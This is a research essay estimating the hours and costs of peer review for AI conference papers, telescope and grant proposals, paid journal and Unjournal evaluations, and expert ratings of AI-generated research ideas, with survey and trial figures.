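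Other objections are harder to answer with a simulation. Authors could exaggerate in their summaries, and readers could rank competing papers low. Ideas that are easy to summarize may do better than they should. 70% of submissions would get no written review from a person. This is a reasonable way to save time for a conference that only needs to choose papers, but many authors submit partly to get comments.

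### AI-written reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, added one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating these reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers. Each paper still had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and AAAI recruited more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. The AI reviews may have added to the work, since some people found them too long. If two reviewers per paper each spent five minutes reading its AI review, that would take about 3,800 hours in total.

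A conference would save more reviewer time by replacing a human review with an AI one. Replacing one of three human reviews for every NeurIPS 2026 paper would save about 61,000 hours, assuming two hours per review. The AAAI results offer some support for doing this, because survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors.

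49% of the committee members who responded said the AI review missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. The respondents were volunteers and could see which reviews were AI-written.

Replacing several human reviewers with AI would be riskier than replacing one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from Nature journals and reports that pairs of AI reviews overlapped by 21.0%, while pairs of human reviews overlapped by 3.1%. A second AI review is therefore likely to add less than a second human one.

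### Whether AI saves reviewers time

In a survey by Kim and colleagues after ICML 2026, half of the 1,311 reviewers said they had used a language model. Of those, 76.3% said they spent less time as a result and 12.5% said they spent more. The paper does not report how many hours they saved or added.

These answers are weak evidence that AI saves reviewers time. Reviewers gave them about two months after the review period, and people who find AI helpful are more likely to use it. The *ReviewFlow* participants also reported saving time, but the timings did not confirm it.

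ICML also ran a randomized experiment in which some reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their text, while others could not use it at all. Scores and decisions were nearly identical under the two policies, and reviews were 5.5–7% longer when AI was allowed. The experiment didn't compare how long reviewers spent. It also understates the effects of AI, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway.

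Reviewers in a much smaller trial did estimate how many minutes they saved. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) describes a system that checked submissions to BOSC, a software conference, before people reviewed them. Ten of the 15 reviewers who answered said it saved them at least three minutes per review, and two of those ten said it saved more than 15 minutes. Three minutes is less than 2% of a three-hour review. The system also made reviews more thorough by testing whether the software ran, which many reviewers would not have checked themselves.

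*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarize papers and phrase their judgements but did not reduce their total reviewing time, because they had to verify what it wrote. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on submitted reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer and more informative, but revising them must have taken extra time.

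A randomized experiment at NeurIPS 2026 could produce better data on reviewing time. It assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, open-ended use of a language model, or use with more guidance. The conference's software records every prompt and reply. If these records include timestamps, they could show how long reviewers use the AI, but not how long they read the paper elsewhere. To find out whether AI saves time overall, the organizers would also have to time the reviews written without it.

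## Grant and telescope proposals

Reviewing a telescope proposal takes about 40 minutes, and reviewing a typical research grant proposal takes around 5 hours. Unlike a paper, a proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet, so reviewers have to judge whether the work is worth doing and whether the applicants can do it. They usually score a batch of proposals against each other, because the funder or observatory can support only some of them. Many funders, unlike journals, then hold a panel meeting. Applicants still spend far more time writing proposals than reviewers spend assessing them.

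### About 40 minutes per telescope proposal

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile, receives about 900 proposals every six months. It divides them among 13 panels of six astronomers. Until 2018 all six read every proposal their panel received, or about 70 each. ESO then cut the number of first readers per proposal to three, which should have roughly halved each astronomer's load.

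Merrifield and Saari proposed a different solution in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), after describing a reviewer who had three weeks to assess 113 ESO proposals. Under their system, called distributed peer review, everyone who submits a proposal reviews a few submitted by others.

*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this system at ESO. In 2018, 172 volunteers each submitted one proposal and agreed to review eight. The regular panels also judged these proposals, and only they decided who got telescope time.

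Of the 147 reviewers who reported their time, 41 took 15 to 30 minutes per proposal, 62 took 30 to 45 minutes and 44 took longer. These times include writing comments. If the slowest group averaged an hour, the overall mean was 40 minutes, and eight proposals took just over five hours. At that speed, 113 proposals would take 75 hours, or nearly two weeks of full-time work. Kerzendorf and colleagues don't give the proposals' length, so the time per page is unknown.

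Sixty-nine reviewers spent less time on proposals in their own field, and 15 spent more. Ninety-one of the 147 said they had struggled with proposals outside their expertise or might have been unfair to them.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing which proposals different groups ranked in the top quarter. Two groups of three trial reviewers agreed on 41% of these proposals, compared with 45% for similar groups of regular panelists and 25% expected by chance, so distributed review was about as consistent as the panels' first round. The trial's ranking and the panels' first-round ranking shared 37% of their top-quarter proposals.

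After the panels met, that overlap fell to 26%, almost exactly what chance would produce. The meetings changed the panels' own rankings so much that only 56% of the trial proposals in the top quarter beforehand were still there afterwards. The discussions may have corrected mistakes or introduced new ones, and the rankings alone can't show which. The comparison is also noisy, and it excludes 36 weak proposals that the panels eliminated before meeting and would probably have agreed on most easily.

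Other observatories have gone further than ESO's trial. Gemini tested distributed review in 2014 and now uses it for a programme that allocates up to 10% of its time. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that some of the astronomers who declined to take part in the test thought ten proposals were too many to review. ALMA, a radio observatory, tried distributed review on 249 proposals and then became the first observatory to allocate most of its time this way. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) describes the results.

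### Five hours per grant review, plus the meeting

Grant proposals take much longer. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had applied to, reviewed for or sat on panels of two British funders, the Medical Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The 627 reviewers reported a median of 5 hours per application. Professors took 4 hours and lecturers 6.

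The 76 panelists who responded spent 33 hours preparing for a meeting, and another 26 hours if the meeting included interviews. Only 11% of the people contacted for the surveys replied, so these figures may not be typical.

*Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* reports an older survey that asked 258 biomedical grant reviewers how long they spent on each proposal, including reading, writing and attending panels. Of these, 15% said three hours or less, 30% said four to six hours, and 10% said more than 24. The median among those who gave a time was four to six hours. Neither survey separates reading from writing.

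In the biomedical survey, 72% of grant reviewers said they always or often reviewed in their own time, and only 7% had protected time for it. If journal reviewers are similar, much of the "donation" discussed earlier comes from reviewers rather than their employers.

Comparable hours for the largest American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), are hard to find. But *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* describes panels at a smaller organization, the American Institute of Biological Sciences, that had about ten reviewers and covered an average of 25 applications in two days. Assuming eight-hour days, the meetings took about 6.4 hours of reviewers' time per application, not counting preparation or travel.

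Pollitt and colleagues cite a study which found that all the reviewers of a proposal to Horizon 2020, the European Union programme that included the European Research Council, together spent four to six days on it, or 30 to 45 hours at 7.5 hours a day. British costs suggest a similar total. They estimate £1,793 of reviewers' time and £911 of panelists' time per application, which would pay for about 45 hours at an assumed £60 an hour.

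It isn't clear that panel meetings are worth the time they take. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) cites studies in which discussion affected the outcome for roughly 10% to 13% of applications. In another study, the panel's final scores were close to the average of the scores reviewers had given beforehand, so the funder could have used the average and skipped the meeting.

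### Applicants bear most of the cost

In the British survey, lead applicants spent a median of 25 days preparing an application and co-applicants spent 6. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States, who reported similar effort. Their average proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and co-investigators 55 hours. Proposals that took longer to write were no more likely to succeed.

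The best-known national estimate comes from Australia, where Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed 285 researchers who had applied to the National Health and Medical Research Council in 2012 for *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*. New proposals took an average of 38 working days to prepare, and resubmissions took 28. All 3,727 proposals together took about 550 years of work. With eight-hour days, that is about 507 working years of 2,000 hours, nearly three times the estimate for reviewing ICLR 2027. The council funded about one proposal in five.

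Several studies have divided the full cost between applicants, reviewers and funders:

| Study | Applicants | Reviewers and panels | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK research councils, 2006 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Graves and colleagues, Australia, 2011 | 85% | 9% | 5% |
| Pollitt and colleagues, UK, 2026 | 89% | 11% | Not counted |

The first two rows come from Guthrie and colleagues' summary. Much of the difference between the two British studies comes from how they classified applicants' work after the reviews. The 2006 study counted the time applicants spent modifying proposals as part of reviewing, whereas Pollitt and colleagues counted applicants' work after the reviews, 12% of the total, as an applicant cost. Moving that 12% would leave 76% for preparing applications and 24% for everything afterwards, close to the earlier result.

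The 2006 study put the total at £196 million a year. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's summary, *RCUK peer review consultation*, 84% of this covers both preparing and reviewing full proposals. Sastry's *A Dangerous Economy*, a critique written around the start of 2007, attributes the 84% to universities preparing applications, which seems to be a misreading.

Accounts also differ on the cost as a share of the grants. Pollitt and colleagues put it at 13% of the funding awarded. Sastry puts it at 20%, because he divides by a smaller total of less than £1 billion. He contrasts this with the block grants that British universities received based on periodic assessments of whole departments. Those assessments cost less than 1% of the money they allocated.

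Pollitt and colleagues' own estimate is also that applications cost 13% of the money awarded. The average application cost £24,445, which was 2.9% of the £849,030 requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, and dividing 2.9% by 0.23 gives 13%. With a success rate of 15%, the same applications would cost 19% of the money awarded. A funder can therefore become much less efficient simply because more people apply.

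Some of the time applicants spend is useful even when their proposals are rejected. In the British survey, 80% of respondents said applying had advanced or refined their thinking, and 85% said it helped them develop collaborations. The full cost is an upper limit on what a funder could save, since researchers would still have to plan their work.

### The Canadian dispute

Gordon and Poulin argued in 2009 that Canada could drop peer review for small grants. They estimated that preparing and reviewing an application cost $40,000, more than the $30,000 needed to give each qualified researcher a basic grant. A reply in the same journal said they had overestimated the cost relative to the grant by a factor of 26, which would make it about 5% of a basic grant.

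Guthrie and colleagues conclude that the true figure lies between the two estimates, because neither side justified its estimate of how long applications take. At an assumed rate of $75 an hour, $40,000 would pay for about 530 hours, three times what American applicants reported to von Hippel and von Hippel. The reply's figure would pay for about 20 hours, which may be too few even for a short proposal, so a figure between the two seems right.

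The proposal was also less radical than its title suggested. In comments on the blog post *Why eliminate the peer-review of baseline grants?* (2009), Gordon said that basic grants would use about half of an agency's budget and that researchers would still compete for the rest. Another commenter pointed out that the Canadian agency already funded about 70% of applicants. The case for skipping review is strongest where grants are small and most applicants get one, because review then does little to change who is funded. The main objection in the comments was that spreading money thinly would leave the best research underfunded.

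Pollitt and colleagues suggest a similar "basic research income" for researchers who meet a quality standard. They expect it to reduce the pressure to apply for other grants, but no one has measured whether it would.

### Shorter proposals

A less drastic option is to shorten proposals. The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation limited them to 1,200 words. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants reported spending about seven days on each proposal and received a decision within six to eight weeks.

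Seven days per application is far less than the average of 34 that Herbert and colleagues found, but these grants were small, with a median budget of about $60,000 to $75,000. In the first round, 74 eligible applications at 6.8 days each took about 500 days of work, and six of them shared $275,000. If a day of a researcher's time costs $400 (again an assumption), applicants spent about $200,000 worth of time. By the fourth round, the number of eligible applications had fallen to 31 and the cost of applicants' time to about $95,000, for $330,000 in grants.

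Shortening the forms may not save time when the grants stay large. After Australia's national council streamlined its application, the estimated total time spent on applications rose by 67 years of work, to 614. Guthrie and colleagues say this may be because researchers set aside a fixed share of their time for applications. Sastry had made much the same objection to the British councils' plans, arguing that effort depends on how much is at stake rather than how much information the form requires.

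Even when a funder asks for an outline first, most of the cost can arise before it rejects anyone. In New Zealand's Marsden Fund, according to a study that Pollitt and colleagues cite, writing proposals made up over 80% of the total cost, and first-stage proposals accounted for three-quarters of that, so about 60% of the total cost arose before the fund had eliminated any applicants. When NSF introduced short preliminary proposals in 2012 and rejected 75% of them, the number of applications rose, perhaps because the short proposals were easier to write.

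Funders can save reviewers' time more reliably. In an Australian trial described by Guthrie and colleagues, shorter forms and smaller panels cut review costs by an estimated 33% to 78%, while about 75% of funding decisions stayed the same. But if reviewing is 9% of the full cost, as Graves and colleagues estimated, these changes save only 3% to 7% overall.

### Lotteries among good proposals

Some funders now use lotteries to help choose proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses one for proposals close to the funding line, and the British Academy has been trying one for small-grant applications that meet its criteria. Supporters argue that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, and that a draw is cheaper and less open to bias.

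Pollitt and colleagues know of no evaluation of these lotteries that looked at costs. They expect a draw among short outlines to save money, but not a draw at the funding line, because applicants still have to write full proposals and reviewers still have to read them. A lottery could raise the total cost if more weak applicants applied because they thought they had a better chance. One objection is that a draw is unfair because it ignores whatever reviewers do know about which proposal is better.

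### Applicants as reviewers

Distributed review has better data. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Applicants as reviewers*, evaluated a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, which put 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences through both distributed review and its usual panel. Reviewers recorded their time for each review:

| | Applicants | Panel |
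|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | About 320 | 8 |
| Mean time per review | 76 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Mean reviewing time per person | 5.6 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Total time, including shortlisting and the panel meeting | 1,763 hours | 279 hours |
| Total time per proposal submitted | 12.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Time from start to finish | About 6 weeks | 13–14 weeks |

The funder completed distributed review in half the time of the panel process, but distributed review took more than six times as many hours of work. Each proposal received about ten reviews from applicants. The panel process used far fewer reviews because foundation staff eliminated half of the proposals and two panelists reviewed each of the others. With three reviews per proposal instead of ten, the applicants would still have spent about 530 hours.

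The panelists' written reviews took only about 90 of the panel's 279 hours. Shortlisting and the meeting took the other two-thirds, so a survey of reviewing time alone would have missed most of the work.

Spending 5.6 hours on reviews adds little to the days or weeks an applicant spends writing a proposal. Distributed review also guarantees enough reviewers, because their number grows with the number of proposals. Butters and colleagues cite a trial by UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the British research councils, in which distributed review shortened the time to a decision by 53% to 65%.

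Applicants selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. Eight of the applicants' ten had reached the panel's discussion, so the two groups disagreed mostly about which of the stronger proposals to fund.

Applicants' decisions were also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners kept their funding, and no proposal won every time. Differences between proposals explained only 8.9% of the variation in scores, so two reviews of the same proposal would correlate at about 0.09, less than half the estimate for ICLR 2027. The averages of two sets of ten reviews would correlate at about 0.49, only slightly higher than for sets of three reviews at ICLR, though interdisciplinary proposals may be unusually hard to agree on.

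The main objection to distributed review is that applicants can improve their chances by marking down their rivals. A few applicants in the German trial gave scores well below everyone else's. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest score for each proposal, which removed most of these low scores, but Butters and colleagues can't rule out subtler strategies. A funder can remove this incentive by dividing proposals into pools and having applicants review only proposals from a pool they aren't competing in. This works less well when a call covers many fields, because fewer suitable reviewers remain for each proposal.

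NSF tried another solution in a pilot with 131 applications, rewarding applicants when the scores they gave matched those of other reviewers. That discourages sabotage, but it also encourages reviewers to guess the popular opinion instead of stating their own, which could hurt unconventional proposals.

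## Paid evaluators at The Unjournal and in journal trials

Researchers who evaluate papers for The Unjournal, a nonprofit that pays them, report spending a mean of 9.6 hours and a median of 8 hours on each evaluation. Both figures are higher than those in any of the journal surveys. But economists report spending about a day on an ordinary unpaid review, so the field probably explains more of the difference than payment does. In three journal trials, paid reviewers returned their reports sooner, but the trials didn't measure how many hours they worked.

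### A report and nine ratings

The Unjournal started in 2022 and covers mainly economics, social science and policy. It chooses papers that are already public, often working papers that no journal has published yet, and pays experts to evaluate them. It publishes the evaluations, which the evaluators can sign or leave anonymous, but doesn't accept or reject the papers.

In its *Guidelines for evaluators*, The Unjournal asks for a written report like one for a prestigious journal, plus nine ratings. Seven are percentiles that rank the paper on qualities such as methods and clarity against serious research in the same area that the evaluator has read over the past three years. The other two rate, from 0 to 5, the level of journal that should publish the paper and the level that probably will.

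Evaluators give each rating a 90% credible interval, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, an evaluator might rate a paper's methods at 70, with an interval from 50 to 85.

### Hours and pay

The hours come from *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025), its founder's analysis of 111 evaluations. They are self-reported and range from 3 to 32. The evaluators had a median of 10 years in their field and had reviewed a median of 22.5 papers. Only 11 of the 70 who gave a number had done more than 100 earlier reviews, although Reinstein's summary credits the evaluators with that many.

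According to The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators*, people without public reviewing experience receive $200, and returning or experienced evaluators receive $300 to $400. Each amount includes $100 for finishing on time. In August 2025 The Unjournal cut its target for average pay from $450 to $350 because of funding concerns. The $350 includes prizes for the best evaluations, according to *How to get involved*.

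The current target payment works out at $36 an hour, at 9.6 hours per evaluation. Most of the 111 evaluations probably date from before the target was cut from the equivalent of $47 an hour. A newcomer who takes the average time and wins no prize earns $21 an hour. The Unjournal's *Management Committee Members* advertises $57.50 an hour for committee work.

The Unjournal estimates that each additional package of evaluations costs about $1,700. If a package contains two evaluations at $350 each, the evaluators receive $700, less than half of the total.

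### Why an evaluation takes a day

The length of economics papers is the easiest explanation to check. The guidelines cite a 2022 survey by Charness and colleagues in which economists reported a mean and median of about one day per review. An eight-hour day would match The Unjournal's median and be 1.6 hours below its mean. If the two groups are comparable, pay, publication and ratings together add less than two hours per review.

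The comparison is rough, because many economists in that survey answered in half days or whole days. The Unjournal also shows its evaluators the one-day figure, which could affect how long they work or how many hours they report. And in a survey by Puehringer and colleagues, Austrian social scientists, many of them economists, reported a median of 6 hours.

Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson's *Is Scholarly Refereeing Productive (at the Margin)?* (2019) gives the lower figure of five hours. This is a "conservative estimate" based on the three economists' own experience, not survey data, so it adds little support to the Publons median.

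The effect of pay is harder to isolate. The Unjournal could compare the hours of evaluators paid different rates, but the higher rates go to more experienced people, who may work faster anyway. Comparing evaluations from before and after the August 2025 cut would be fairer, once there are enough of them.

Publishing evaluations probably makes evaluators more careful. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* argues that public evaluations need to be better communicated than ordinary reviews. But The Unjournal normally publishes every evaluation, so the data contain no private ones for comparison. Comparing signed evaluations with anonymous ones would partially test the effect.

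The ratings add work. One evaluator found the questions "annoying after spending time on referee report", and others found the interval sliders confusing. Evaluators still seem to take the task seriously. *Unjournal data update* found that none of 95 evaluations gave the same score throughout, and only 6 of 851 intervals had identical upper and lower bounds. Nobody has reported how long the ratings take, although software could easily time them.

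The Unjournal's *Written Evaluation guidelines*, a draft of its new form, let evaluators use AI for specific tasks such as literature searches, but not to generate overall ratings. They also say to expect "~8+ hours of human work". About half of the evaluations in Reinstein's data took eight hours or less, so that expectation could raise the average.

### Three journal trials

In the first trial, at the *Journal of Public Economics*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 reviewers to four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. A third was promised $100 for meeting a four-week deadline. Reviewers in the fourth were told that the journal would publish their turnaround times.

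The shorter deadline alone reduced the median review time by about 12 days, and the $100 payment reduced it by another 8. Publishing reviewers' turnaround times had a smaller effect. None of the changes much affected the share of people who agreed to review or the quality of their reports. After the cash offer ended, reviewers who had been offered it were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline, so the money doesn't seem to have weakened their other reasons for reviewing promptly.

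A later trial tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*, a specialist medical journal. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports that the journal offered $250 with every invitation to review a research paper during alternate two-week periods between September 2023 and March 2024, and no payment during the other periods.

Besides paying reviewers, *Biology Open* signed contracts with them in advance and promised authors a reviewed decision within seven working days, in a pilot in the second half of 2024. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports that the pilot included all manuscripts assigned to two of the journal's ten editors. There were only 20 manuscripts, and *Biology Open 2024* gives their average time to a decision as 4.6 working days.

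*Biology Open* extended paid peer review to most new submissions in spring 2025, paying £220 per manuscript. Reviewers receive nothing if their report is late or poor. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the results for that year.

| | *Critical Care Medicine*, no offer | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, conventional | *Biology Open*, £220 |
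|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Reviews completed after acceptance | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Time taken | 12 days per review (median) | 11 days per review (median) | 37.7 working days to first decision (mean) | 5.5 working days to first decision (mean) |
| Editors' rating of reports | 75 out of 100 (median) | 75 out of 100 (median) | – | Fewer low scores than conventional |

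At *Critical Care Medicine*, the difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance. The share of invitations that led to a finished review rose from 42% to 50%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

The 414 paid invitations produced 206 reviews, which cost $51,500. At the unpaid rate, they would have produced about 175. The journal therefore spent roughly $1,600 for each additional review, because most of the money went to people who would have reviewed anyway. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

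*Biology Open* reported much larger effects. Its editors needed about 1.5 invitations for each finished review under the paid system and 5 under the conventional one. But the comparison wasn't randomized. The paid reviewers had already signed up for fast reviewing, so we would expect them to accept more often. *Biology Open 2025* (Gorelick, 2026) also notes that some papers went through conventional review because the journal had no contracted reviewer with the right expertise. It may have been harder to find reviewers for those papers under either system.

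The journal's overall speed is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which papers went to paid reviewers. Across all reviewed papers, the median time to a first decision fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days in 2025. But payment may not be the main cause, because the journal introduced contracts and strict deadlines at the same time. At the *Journal of Public Economics*, a shorter deadline had sped up reviews more than a $100 payment did.

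Whether quality held up is less clear. Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, cites a steady acceptance rate as evidence that reviewing stayed rigorous, but the rate could stay steady even if reviewers missed more errors. The editors who scored the reports presumably knew which reviewers had been paid. None of the three trials tested whether paid reviewers found more planted errors than unpaid ones.

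### Fees compared with wages

None of these results includes reviewers' hours, so the hourly rates for the journals in the table below are based on assumed times. These are one day for the economics journal, from the survey of economists, and four to six hours for the other two, from the earlier estimates.

| Who pays | Fee | Hours per review | Fee per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics* | $100 | 8 | $12.50 |
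| *Critical Care Medicine* | $250 | 4–6 | $42–63 |
| *Biology Open* | £220 (just under $300) | 4–6 | About $50–75 |
| The Unjournal, current target | $350 | 9.6 | $36 |

The *Critical Care Medicine* fee is higher than the $179 median wage cost that LeBlanc and colleagues found, but it works out to less per hour than the $69.25 American hourly wage that Aczel and colleagues used. At that wage, the time spent on an average Unjournal evaluation is worth $665, nearly twice the target payment. The Unjournal's evaluators are therefore partly donating their time too, unless they value it at much less than an average academic wage.

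The Unjournal's pay of $36 an hour may well be close to what evaluators think their time is worth. Hadavand and colleagues value a reviewer's hour at $35, about 60% of the wage they assume, because studies find that people value time outside paid work at less than their wage. This doesn't show that $36 is enough to recruit every expert The Unjournal needs, since people who value their time more highly would decline.

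Reviewers' fees also leave out the cost of running a payment system. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) reports that the *Biology Open* pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000, of which £16,820 went to reviewers and the rest to legal fees, software and staff. The pilot therefore cost at least £2,500 for each of its 20 manuscripts, though some of that paid for one-time setup.

The continuing cost is probably much lower. If all 189 submissions that *Biology Open* sent for review in 2025 had received two paid reviews, the fees would have come to about £83,000, or roughly £550 for each of the 152 articles it published.

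### The proposed $450 fee

James Heathers, a researcher known for finding errors in published papers, has proposed that reviewers charge commercial publishers $450 per review. At the American wage above, this would pay for 6.5 hours. ORIGINal Thoughts, the blog of a publishing-services company, points out that all three trials paid less than $450, so none of them tested the proposal.

Pagliaro, Della Pina and Ciriminna (2026) argue in *Ending the Peer Review Crisis* that journals must share their revenue with reviewers because academics will otherwise keep withdrawing from reviewing. *Economics Peer-Review* (2023) makes a narrower proposal to pay for prompt reports, which fits the trial evidence better.

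The Unjournal adds that unpaid reviewing unfairly burdens generous people. Unpaid work also offers little to experts outside universities, who get less career benefit from academic service. Paid reviewers might have less reason to please an editor who will later judge their papers, but they would have a new reason to please whoever hires them.

Opponents worry about that new incentive. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's wrong with paying for peer review* (2021) warns that some people would review papers outside their field for the money, or tell editors what they want to hear. Journals that charge authors on publication would have to pay for reviews of rejected papers but earn nothing from them, so editors might favour lenient reviewers. *Biology Open* has shown no sign of such leniency so far, accepting 59% of papers under paid review and 61% under conventional review.

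Cost is a bigger obstacle. At 4.6 reviews per published article, a fee of $450 per review would add about $2,100 to the cost of each article. Paying for all 21.8 million reviews in Aczel and colleagues' estimate at that rate would cost $9.8 billion a year. Heathers's proposal would cost less because it covers only commercial publishers, but those publishers might pass the cost on to authors and libraries.

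Most of the fees could also go to the established researchers whom editors already invite most often. This imbalance is likely to persist, according to NeuroDojo (2025), a blog that discusses the *Critical Care Medicine* trial.

*Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) asks whether payment would still work if many journals adopted it. *Biology Open* may attract reviewers partly because few other journals pay. If they all paid, it would lose that advantage, and reviewers would have no more time to review. Fees could still bring in people who currently review little, but each trial took place at a single journal, so the trials can't show how many.

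Few publishers have tried to build a business on paid reviewing. Jonas Kunst founded one, advances.in, to pay both reviewers and editors. After four years, he told Times Higher Education that the experience had been an "uphill battle" (*Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?*, 2026).

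## Rating AI-generated research ideas

An expert takes about half an hour to rate a written research idea, slightly less than reviewers spend on a telescope proposal. The best evidence comes from two linked Stanford studies. In the first, researchers rated ideas from people and from an AI system. In the second, other researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out some of those ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell sharply once reviewers could see the results.

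### Half an hour per idea

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) appears to be the first large study of AI-generated ideas to record reviewing time. Its 79 reviewers, all researchers in natural language processing, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as coding or reducing bias. People wrote 49 of the ideas, spending an average of 5.5 hours on each, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest.

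Reviewers reported a mean of 31.7 minutes per review and a median of 30, with answers ranging from 5 to 120. They wrote 232 words on average and earned $25 per review, or about $47 an hour. The times come from a question at the end of the review form, and many reviewers probably rounded to the nearest half hour.

The human ideas averaged 902 words and the AI ideas 1,186. At an assumed 200 words a minute, reading one takes five or six minutes, so reviewers spent most of the half hour on other work. On the form, they were asked to give five scores from 1 to 10 and justify each in at least two or three sentences. They were also encouraged to search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new.

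| Mean score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

For the last column, one author picked the best ideas from the system's output instead of using the system's ranking. This is also expert rating, but the paper doesn't report how long it took.

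The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in every test. But the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the system generated and sorted many ideas, while each person contributed one. The system produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Most of the people came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary by their own standards.

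Reviewers didn't agree much about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups put the same ideas near the top or bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024. Ideas may be harder to judge than finished papers, but each idea also had fewer reviews than a conference paper usually gets, which lowers agreement between the groups.

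### About 100 hours to carry out an idea

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ratings changed once the ideas were carried out. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, who had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper of at least four pages. The researchers could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method.

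The human ideas took an average of 112.6 hours and the AI ideas 93.7. The average across all 43 projects was 102 hours. The paper gives 103, which seems to be the average of the two group averages. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons, and any hours they spent aren't included.

Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code, again without knowing who or what had proposed the idea. They earned $50 per review and reported spending a mean of 52.5 minutes on each, with a median of 45. Both times are less than a third of the three hours estimated earlier for a conference review, though these papers were short.

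| Mean score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance. This supports the claim that the first ratings of the AI ideas were too high, but it is weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

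Luck may explain part of the drop. The AI ideas in the second study had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. If that extra half point came only from generous reviewers, it would have disappeared in a second round of reviews even without any experiments, but most of the 1.9-point drop would remain.

### What the first reviewers missed

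Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the actual results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. With another half hour, reviewers of the proposals might have found some of these weaknesses, but they could not have known the results.

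One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another on datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. Six of the AI ideas included evaluation by human experts or native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognized earlier work more easily in a finished paper, or disappointing results may have led them to score every criterion lower. The second review form also counted papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, five months later than the first, but the human ideas' novelty scores hardly changed.

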